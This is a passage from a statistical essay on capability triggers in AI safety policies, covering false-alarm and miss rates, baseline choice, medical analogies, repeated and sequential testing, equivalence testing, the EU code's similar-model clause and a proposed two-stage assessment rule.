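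The 20% trigger has a false-alarm rate of 27% when the baseline score is 10%. At that rate, there would be about 24 false alarms for the same 8 correct ones, so only about 25% of the alarms would be right.

If real jumps happened in half of all releases, 94% of the alarms from the more accurate trigger would be right, but only 14% would be right if they happened in one release in a hundred. Nobody has measured how often real jumps happen, and the answer depends on which changes matter. Large gains in programming are common, while jumps that make a catastrophe much more likely are presumably rarer.

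The base rate also affects what the developer should conclude when the trigger doesn't fire. In the example with 5% false alarms, the trigger doesn't fire for 87.5 releases out of 100, and 2 of those have a real jump, so the chance of a real jump is 2.3%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, that is above the 2% threshold for acting, so the developer should run the full assessment anyway.

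The next table gives the trigger with the lowest expected cost for each of three cost ratios. The figures are for the 198-question test with a baseline of 50% and a base rate of one in ten, and again only a 20% improvement counts as a real jump.

| Cost of a miss | Act when P exceeds | Cheapest trigger | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 23% rise | 2% | 61% |
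| 10 times as much | 9% | 9% rise | 20% | 15% |
| 50 times as much | 2% | 1% rise | 46% | 3% |

For a developer that considers a miss 50 times as costly as a false alarm, a trigger that fires at a 20% rise would have an expected cost almost three times that of running a full assessment on every model. The best trigger, which fires at a 1% rise, would have an expected cost a little over a third lower than that of assessing every model.

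### Matching the threshold to the action

The same alarm can justify one action but not another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unnecessary round of testing does 1 unit of harm, an unnecessary six-month pause does 100, and failing to take either action after a real jump does 50. The developer should then run the tests when the chance of a real jump is above 2%, and pause when it is above 67%. In the earlier example, an alarm means a 64% chance of a real jump with the more accurate trigger and a 25% chance with the less accurate one. Both are well above the threshold for testing but below the threshold for a pause. If the tests then show that the jump is real, the chance could rise above 67%.

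Broadly, the "notably more capable" trigger in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led only to more tests, which Anthropic wanted to finish within about a month. If those tests couldn't show that the model was far enough below a dangerous level, the company would treat the model as having reached it and add stronger safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it might do this for a substantial period with models that hadn't been shown to be close to that level, so it was accepting false alarms about safeguards to avoid misses.

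The policy also had a rule for pausing training. If a model needed stronger security that Anthropic couldn't immediately provide, the company would pause the training of any other model that reached the same effective compute. Because the rule required no rise above the first model's effective compute, noise could easily trigger it. The rule was still reasonable because it applied only after the company had failed to rule out danger in the first model. P was already high by then, and a model of similar ability would probably need the same security.

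Anthropic considers a similar approach for automated AI research in version 3.4, where earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards.

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would delay using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve the next one. This is stricter than testing but milder than a pause. A false alarm would probably do the company little harm, because it could keep using its previous model for research and would lose very little by waiting if the new one is no better.

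Misses would reduce the time gained by waiting. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, as it would with a trigger that never missed one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would gain about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

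An expensive action doesn't always prevent much harm. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Because C_M counts only the harm an action prevents, a developer would need much stronger evidence of a jump to justify that delay than to justify a waiting period that gains more time.

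### Which error is worse

Advocates of caution argue that misses are far worse than false alarms because the harm may be irreversible. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She adds that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down, which she counts as the same minor harm.

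*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that waiting until a model is close to a harmful level before slowing down is dangerous, even if developers know where that level is, because slowing down may take longer than they expect. This supports a trigger that fires early and often.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever P is above 0.1%. With a base rate of one in ten, a 198-question test will rarely bring P down that far. The argument for caution then supports stopping whatever the scores are, which makes the trigger irrelevant. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants AI companies to stop, and considers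 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

The opposing case is that an unnecessary pause could also do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments. In his later essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he supports slowing down.

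Anthropic argues in version 3.4 that if one company paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Under the cost rule, competitors that carry on raise C_F, and they lower C_M because one company's pause prevents less harm. A single developer therefore needs stronger evidence to pause than an industry that can pause together.

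Much of the disagreement depends on whether a pause is reversible. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring a long slump. KatjaGrace thinks AI development would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people would still want such a useful technology. If she is right, a false alarm would only delay AI while a miss could be catastrophic, so a small P is enough to justify a pause. If wolajacy is right, a pause could itself be a permanent loss.

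These are short arguments, not studies, and none of them establishes how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss when the trigger leads to a pause. The comparison is easier when the trigger leads to more testing, because a developer can stop an unnecessary round of tests at any time. People who disagree about pausing could still agree on a low threshold for more testing.

### How false alarms can lead to misses

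Even when each false alarm does little harm, many of them can weaken a rule. If three alarms in four are false, staff may start treating the full assessment as a formality and look less carefully when a jump is real. This risk is plausible, but there doesn't seem to be any published evidence of it at AI companies.

There is better evidence that acting too often makes the tests worse. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent testing was crowding out thorough testing. It also wanted to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", and reported that taking three extra days on its last round had produced better evaluations.

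The three-month rule scheduled tests by date, so its extra tests weren't strictly false alarms. But a percentage trigger that fired for a quarter of unchanged models would put similar pressure on the same teams. Rushed elicitation lowers a model's score, so testing constantly to catch every jump could cause more misses.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that a threshold based on training compute can give outside evaluators too many large but harmless models to review while excluding small, dangerous ones. It says such thresholds are useful at best as an initial filter.

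False alarms also make a rule easier to attack. Westover expects heavy pressure to keep developing AI, and thinks this pressure will help companies get dangerous models past checks that rely on judgment. A record of unnecessary alarms would give those companies a good argument for raising the threshold. A developer could prepare for this by publishing the false-alarm rate it expects. If it has said that three in four alarms will be false, three false alarms in a row are no reason to think the rule is broken.

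### How doctors judge a change in a blood test

Doctors face a similar problem when they compare a patient's blood test with an earlier one. They can use the reference change value (RCV), the percentage by which two results must differ to exceed normal variation:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the variation in the laboratory's measurements, and CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages of the average result. The √2 is there because both results vary. Z sets the false-alarm rate. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, gives Z as 1.96 for a 5% rate and 2.58 for a 1% rate, counting changes in both directions. It also warns that a large difference may come from a problem with the sample instead of a change in the patient. Similarly, a jump in an AI model's score may come from the test setup.

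In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Their laboratory's variation was 2.5%, and they took the variation within a person to be 4.7%. With Z at 2.58, the RCV is √2 × 2.58 × √(2.5² + 4.7²), or about 19%.

The same formula works for a benchmark if the standard error of a score, as a percentage of that score, replaces the variation in the blood test. With 198 questions and Z at 1.96, the RCV is about 59% for a baseline score of 10%, about 20% for a baseline of 50%, and about 10% for a baseline of 80%. These are new calculations that include only sampling error.

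Different blood tests also need very different percentage limits. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* calculated reference change values (RCVs) for 17 substances. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they ranged from 3% for sodium to 103% for direct bilirubin. The same test can also need different limits in different laboratories. The paper's RCV for creatinine at a 1% false-alarm rate was 27%, compared with 19% in Yilmaz's laboratory. A policy that sets one percentage for every AI benchmark doesn't account for such differences.

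The RCV controls only false alarms. Like the 20% trigger, it misses a true change exactly equal to its threshold about half the time, so a doctor worried about misses needs a lower limit.

### Diagnosing kidney injury from a relative rise

Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury partly by how much a patient's creatinine has risen from its baseline. *The Impact of Acute Kidney Injury in the Perioperative Period* describes the standard criterion as a rise of either 0.3 milligrams per deciliter or 50%.

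*The computerized algorithm for renal assessment improves diagnostic accuracy of renal impairment* tested a hospital program with a purely relative rule, which flagged patients whose highest creatinine level was more than 1.5 times the previous reading. Among 1,551 patients with at least one high reading, kidney specialists identified 443 with a kidney injury. The program flagged 379 of them (85.6%) and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 1,108, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. About 97% of its alarms were correct, partly because 29% of the patients had an injury.

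That false-positive rate probably makes the rule look better than it is. The specialists also defined an injury as a rise to at least 1.5 times the baseline, and they used the same blood results. The 1.2% therefore measures only how often the program disagreed with specialists using almost the same rule, and leaves out cases where both were wrong about the patient's kidneys.

Still, noise alone should almost never produce a 50% rise. By Yilmaz's figures, two creatinine results from a stable patient typically differ by about 7.5%, and a 50% rise is more than six times as large. Noise can more easily produce the criterion's fixed rise of 0.3 milligrams per deciliter. That is a 15% rise for a patient with a baseline of 2, which noise would produce about 2% of the time, and a 10% rise for a patient with a baseline of 3, which noise would produce about 9% of the time. These calculations assume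 that the percentage variation stays the same at higher levels. False alarms from the fixed rise are therefore concentrated among patients with high baselines, whereas a relative trigger on a benchmark produces most of its false alarms at low baseline scores.

The choice of baseline can matter even more than noise. *A Critical Reassessment of the Kidney Risk Caused by Tetrastarch Products* cites a study in which 25.5% of patients counted as having a kidney injury when the baseline was their latest outpatient reading. The share was 13.7% when the baseline was the first reading after admission, and 38.3% when it was estimated from kidney function.

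### Where the comparison with AI fails

The RCV works best for a patient who is normally stable. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* notes that it also assumes everyone's results naturally vary by the same amount. Real patients often don't meet these conditions. During a week in which Yilmaz's team checked the machines every two hours, 17% of repeat creatinine results differed from the earlier result by more than the RCV, although noise alone should have caused about 1% to do so. Many of those patients had presumably become healthier or sicker.

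AI models fit the assumption even less well. A new model is a different system that its developer built to be better than the last one, so "no change" is a useful reference point but not the normal state. The noise in its score also depends on its ability and on the test setup. Unlike creatinine measurements, test scores have a maximum and can be inflated by training on the answers.

Hospitals also have far more data to correct their rules. Yilmaz and colleagues had 5,484 usable comparisons from one week. Doctors can also follow patients and use other tests to find out whose kidneys were failing. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, and often nobody can tell afterward whether a jump in dangerous capability was real.

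The costs of errors are easier to estimate in medicine too. *Does NGAL reduce costs?* modeled 10,000 emergency patients to compare two ways of diagnosing kidney injury. It assumed that patients with missed injuries went home and came back sicker, while false alarms led to hospital stays and tests, some of them unnecessary. A hospital can put a price on both kinds of error. It can also treat many of the patients it missed when they return, while an AI developer may not get a chance to correct its mistake after a catastrophe.

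An AI developer that has kept its old model can test it again as often as it likes. Doctors don't have this advantage, because they can't go back to last month and take another blood sample from a patient.

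## Baselines, combined tests and repeated checks

A trigger that fires at a 20% rise can miss a doubling of the score if the developer compares each model only with the one before it. If each model is truly 15% better than the last, five rises in a row multiply the score by 1.15⁵, or 2.01, though no single rise reaches 20%.

### Rolling and fixed baselines

A baseline that moves up with every model is a rolling baseline. With a small test, noise makes the trigger more likely to catch this gradual doubling. Suppose the score starts at 30% and each model answers a different set of 198 questions. A 20% trigger then has a 32% to 39% chance of firing at each step, and a more than 90% chance of firing at least once in the five steps. With 1,980 questions per model, the chance of firing at least once falls to a little over half, and with a perfect test it is zero. A more precise test therefore makes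 the trigger more likely to miss the doubling, so the developer has to change the baseline instead. These new calculations use the same assumptions as the earlier tables for the 20% trigger.

If the baseline stays fixed at the first model, the second rise takes the score 32% above it and the trigger fires. But every later model also scores more than 20% above the first, so the trigger keeps firing even when nothing has changed since the last assessment. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful once the benchmark saturates and the developer has to move to a harder one. The original model may score close to zero on the new benchmark, and a relative rise from there means very little.

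The best compromise is probably to compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment. Small rises then add up until they fire the trigger. The developer assesses that model, and it becomes the new baseline. In the example, this would happen at every second model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked this way. So does METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, whose trigger is a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last model that had the full evaluation.

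*The Moving Target* (2026) uses the rolling approach. It compares three generations of open chat models in adjacent pairs and estimates how large a difference noise would produce if both models in a pair had the same success rate. This is a sensible check on one step, but a trigger built the same way could fail to fire when each step is within the noise, even if the first and third generations clearly differ.

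### Baselines chosen for their scores

Some developers might run the old model several times and keep the best score. Suppose its true rate is 50% and the developer takes the best of five runs on the same 198 questions. That score will average about 53%. If the new model gets one run on fresh questions, a 20% trigger's false-alarm rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, but its chance of catching a true 20% rise falls from 50% to 24%. (This assumes that question noise and answer noise are equal, as before.)

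Averaging the five runs removes the bias, and taking the best of five for both models removes most of it. The same bias appears when a developer uses the highest-scoring of several similar models as its baseline, since the top score is probably partly due to luck. With a rolling baseline, a lucky score can set off a false alarm, then become the next baseline and hide a real rise.

Jerry Kaplan saw a similar effect in his study of how further training changes a model's behavior. In a preliminary run on seven traits, he picked the two with the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for them. One trait had dropped by about 18 points in the preliminary run but dropped by 12 on the new questions. He noted that some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose a measure because it showed a large effect. The first estimate was rough (7 to 30 points), so noise could also explain the difference.

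### Running several tests

Most developers would run more than one test. If ten tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, then when nothing has changed, at least one fires 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and at least two fire 9% of the time.

The errors usually aren't independent. One change to the test setup can move all ten scores, and if the old model scores low on one test, it may also score low on others. The next table shows the effect of a correlation between the ten errors.

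| Correlation between errors | At least one test fires | At least two fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Correlated tests tend to be wrong together, so a false alarm from only one of them is less likely. Agreement between two such tests is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair takes six tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would find a false difference 26% of the time at the 5% significance level. The simulated rate was 19% because the pairs shared models. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, lowered it to 4%. In real results from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly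 before the correction and three did afterward.

Each way of limiting false alarms also means missing more real jumps, and the increase in misses is largest when only one ability has jumped. The next table gives new calculations, which assume that each test alone would catch the jump 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate and that the tests' errors are independent.

| Rule for ten tests | False alarms | Catches a jump in one field | Catches a jump in all ten |
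|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fires at 5% | 40% | 87% | Over 99% |
| At least two fire at 5% | 9% | 31% | Over 99% |
| Any test fires at 0.5% (Bonferroni) | 5% | 49% | Over 99% |
| The average of all ten fires at 5% | 5% | 20% | Over 99% |

Any of these rules is adequate if a model improves broadly. If it suddenly gets much better only at biology, requiring two tests to fire misses the jump about 70% of the time, and catches most of the rest only because a second test fires by accident. Averaging the scores is even worse. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits didn't move, although two of the traits had shifted.

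Adding questions can make up for a stricter cutoff. With the Bonferroni rule, each of the ten tests would need about 1.9 times as many questions to keep the 80% chance of detection. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a factor of 2.1 for 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. Even without the correction, none of the gaps of two points or less was resolved.

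A trigger also only needs to show that at least one ability improved, not which one. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compared these two goals on ten groups of tasks. In one comparison, the newer model scored higher in all ten groups, by 9 points on average, but a strict correction confirmed only four of the improvements. Pooling the evidence showed that the model had improved in at least one group, using 55% fewer questions than the full set.

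A safety trigger probably shouldn't use a strict correction. Bonferroni protects against false alarms, which are less serious than missed jumps when the only consequence is more testing. A developer could instead let each field trigger its own assessment. A false alarm in cybersecurity would then lead to only a cybersecurity assessment, and the biology test could keep its sensitive threshold.

### Checking again and again

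Developers also test checkpoints during training, and look at partial results while a test is running. Each look is another chance for the result to cross the threshold through noise alone. A 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the developer looks once, at the end. If the developer looks after every tenth of the questions and stops at the first significant result, the rate is about 19%. If the developer tests twenty checkpoints at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%, though shared questions and a shared baseline would lower that.

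Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call repeated checking "peeking". They correct for it by fixing the number of checks in advance and applying the same stricter cutoff at each one. For ten checks, a difference has to exceed about 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. They tried the method on a leaderboard of 206 models, where stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the computing. They did not correct for comparing many models, and a developer screening hundreds of checkpoints would have to.

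Repeated testing can cause misses too. Suppose a model is truly 20% better, so that a 20% trigger fires half the time. If the company reruns the test with fresh questions after each alarm, up to twice, and accepts the first result below the threshold, the alarm stands only if the trigger fires on all three runs, which happens 12.5% of the time. The company may sincerely believe it is checking a surprising result, so the rule should state the number of runs beforehand.

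An always-valid test lets a developer look after every question without raising the false-alarm rate. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, describe one that works like a series of bets. This is a simplified version, adapted here to a 20% trigger:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Give both models a question drawn at random from the pool, and score each answer 1 or 0.
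3. Calculate x = new model's score − 1.2 × old model's score.
4. Multiply the stake by 1 + 0.3x. The stake grows by 30% if only the new model is right, shrinks by 6% if both are right, shrinks by 36% if only the old one is right, and stays the same if both are wrong.
5. Fire the trigger if the stake reaches 20. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

If the true rise is 20% or less, x averages zero or less, so the bets are at best fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, however often the developer checks the results and whenever it stops. If the new model's true rate is 70%, the old one's is 50%, and only the old model is right on 5% of the questions, the stake reaches 20 after about 190 questions.

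The full version of Zhou and colleagues' method decides whether an update made a model better, worse or neither. It also uses an AI judge to choose which answers people should grade, which would help with tests that need expensive experts. A standard method that rarely sends confident AI judgments to people needed more human grades as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. That method works by placing bets, and it had to keep each one small because a rare confident mistake by the judge could have wiped out its stake.

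The betting test suits one comparison better than a long training run. A developer could carry the stake over from checkpoint to checkpoint, but early checkpoints are weak, and it would lose almost everything before any jump came. A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the running total fall below zero:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + xₖ − a)

Here xₖ is the latest rise and a is an allowance for ordinary change. The trigger fires when S reaches a set limit. The chart can also catch gradual doubling. With rises of 15%, an allowance of 5 and a limit of 20, S goes from 10 to 20 and the trigger fires at the second rise. With an allowance of 15 it would never fire, so the developer has to decide how much progress is ordinary. The chart does not have the permanent 5% guarantee, and noise will eventually set it off. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for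 Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) describes this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay.

There is little evidence on how well such methods work for AI, and it concerns changes in behavior or declining performance rather than jumps in capability:

- *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied cumulative-sum charts to conversations in which a model's behavior drifted. With settings developed on another model, they detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations for one model and 1 of 18 for a second. A simple threshold on a different measure caught 11 and 16, but also fired on 6 and 3 of 12 stable conversations.
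- *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) had better results. Its sequential method kept false alarms below the target at every step while a question-answering model faced increasingly hard prompts.
- For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers checked 189 online model services every hour for over four months. That could be half a million checks, and a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced some 27,000 false alarms. They reported a change only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average, and found 37 suspected changes.

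No developer appears to have published a capability trigger that corrects for repeated checks.

### Showing a rise or ruling one out

The betting test above fires only when the answers show a rise of more than 20%. If the true rise is exactly 20%, it fires at most 5% of the time. This suits someone worried about false alarms, but a developer worried about misses should reverse the bet. With x = 1.2 × old score − new score, the stake grows when the rise is smaller than 20%, and the developer may skip the full assessment only once the stake reaches 20. If both models have a true score of 50% and disagree on a fifth of the questions, the stake reaches 20 after about 160 questions.

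Statisticians call the general method equivalence testing. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that it "shifts the burden of proof". An ordinary test assumes that two things are equal and looks for evidence that they differ, whereas an equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least some margin, and anyone who wants to call them equivalent has to show that the difference is smaller. A safety trigger needs only one side of this test, because nobody has to rule out that the new model is worse.

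The next table compares a rule that requires action when the test shows any rise with one that requires action unless the test rules out a 20% rise. Both use a 5% significance level. The old model's true rate is 50%, and the new model's is either the same or 20% higher, at 60%. The figures are new calculations for separate sets of questions.

| Questions per model | False alarms, rise must be shown | Misses, rise must be shown | False alarms, rise must be ruled out | Misses, rise must be ruled out |
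|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 74% | 77% | 5% |
| 198 | 5% | 36% | 44% | 5% |
| 792 | 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

With 50 questions, a developer under the first rule could release a model that is 20% better without a full assessment 74% of the time. Under the second rule, the same test would trigger an assessment of an unchanged model 77% of the time. Companies therefore have a reason to build larger tests under the second rule, but to keep them small under the first.

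The objection to the second rule is that new models are rarely unchanged. With 198 questions, the rule would require an assessment 77% of the time for a model that is truly 10% better. At a baseline of 10%, a developer would need about 3,400 questions per model for an 80% chance of clearing even an unchanged model. The rule could require a company that releases a much better model every few months to assess every model, which may be the right result but would mean that the trigger saves no work.

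Claims of equivalence in AI rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed (smaller or cheaper) version of a model was about as good as the original. None came with a margin, stated in advance, within which the two would count as equivalent. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 math problems, yet on 17.7% of the problems only one version was right. At that rate of disagreement, showing that the versions are within two points would take 2,730 problems. For a typical compressed model on MMLU, a two-point margin would take 2,164 questions and a one-point margin 8,656. Successive frontier models probably disagree more often than that, so showing that they are equivalent would take more questions.

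Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, a point Singh summarizes as "Detection is not certification." A developer also has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it could always choose one that its model passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin worked out from the results only shows which effects the data exclude, and doesn't establish equivalence.

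### The European clause

The EU's code of practice contains the closest thing to an equivalence rule in current AI policy. The code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets a developer skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", and three conditions must hold for each risk. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Third, the new model's scores on relevant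 lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. Minor gains in capability don't count if they bring no material increase in risk.

The developer must show that a model qualifies, since the full set of duties applies otherwise. The code also limits gradual doubling by requiring that a reference model has either been through the full assessment or was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, so a model that skipped parts of the assessment doesn't seem to qualify as the next reference. The exception for older models is less strict, but the developer must still have no reasonable grounds to think that their risks are unacceptable.

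The word "all" makes the margin of error very important. If a developer runs ten independent benchmarks with no margin, a model identical to the baseline has about a 0.1% chance of scoring no higher on every one. Its chance of staying within the margin on all ten is 18% if the margin is one standard error of the difference, and 79% if it is two. But with 198 questions and a baseline of 50%, two standard errors is about ten points, a 20% relative rise, which is too large to call negligible. To shrink that margin to one point, the developer would need about 20,000 questions per model, or fewer with a paired comparison.

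The code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error. The margin of error helps a new model qualify when it scores slightly higher, but the safety margin should make qualifying harder when the test is noisy. Samwald and colleagues give no number for either. A developer with a small test could argue that a five-point rise is within the error, and a regulator could answer that a test with so much error can't show similarity. The regulator has the better argument because the code puts the burden on the developer, but a stated number of points would prevent the dispute.

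METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy based on the code, repeats the clause almost unchanged and doesn't add a number.

### A two-stage rule with a time limit

A two-stage rule uses a light test to decide which models need a more demanding one. In the European code's version, developers run lighter tests at chosen points during a model's life, such as after a set amount of time or training computation, and the results can lead to a full assessment. Developers must also do a full assessment before putting a model on the market, except for any parts that the clause on similar models lets them skip.

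METR's template for companies behind the frontier is closer to a trigger. The company compares its models' scores on inexpensive benchmarks with fixed thresholds, which it deliberately sets low. If a model reaches any one of these thresholds, the company runs a full evaluation. It then repeats the evaluation at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every six months.

The following rule combines those features with the choices above. Its numbers are an example for a developer that wants to catch 20% rises in three fields where baseline scores are near 50%.

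1. **Baseline.** The developer uses the last model that had a full assessment and reruns it beside the new one, with the same number of runs for each.
2. **Screen.** Both models take a 792-question test in each field. A measured rise of 10% in any field leads to a full assessment.
3. **Broken screens.** If a baseline score is above 80% or below 10%, or the two test setups don't match, the developer treats the screen as having fired until it has a better test.
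4. **Full assessment.** The developer treats the model as having a dangerous ability unless the assessment rules it out.
5. **Time limit.** The developer does a full assessment at least every six months, even if no screen has fired and there is no new model.

If the screens' errors are independent, at least one of the three screens fires for an unchanged model about 8% of the time, and the rule misses a 20% rise in a single field about 3% of the time. Suppose the developer releases a model every two months and one in ten has a real jump. The screens would then trigger about 17 full assessments per 100 models and the time limit another 23, for a total of 40, compared with 100 if every model were fully assessed.

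The screen has to be sensitive because the rule catches a real jump only if both stages detect it. If the screen catches 97% of jumps and the full assessment confirms 90% of those, the developer catches 87%. Raising the screen's threshold to 20% would cut the share it catches to 50%, and the whole rule would then catch 45%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 50%. A false alarm in the screen leads to one unnecessary assessment, and it leads to stronger safeguards only if that assessment is also wrong.

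The time limit helps with errors that changing the thresholds can't fix. If a model gains a dangerous ability in a field that none of the three tests covers, the screens may never fire. Someone may also find a much better way to use a model that has already passed. In either case, without a time limit, the developer might not reassess the model until a screen fired for some other reason. The limit means the next full assessment is at most six months away, and the developer can include new fields and methods in it.
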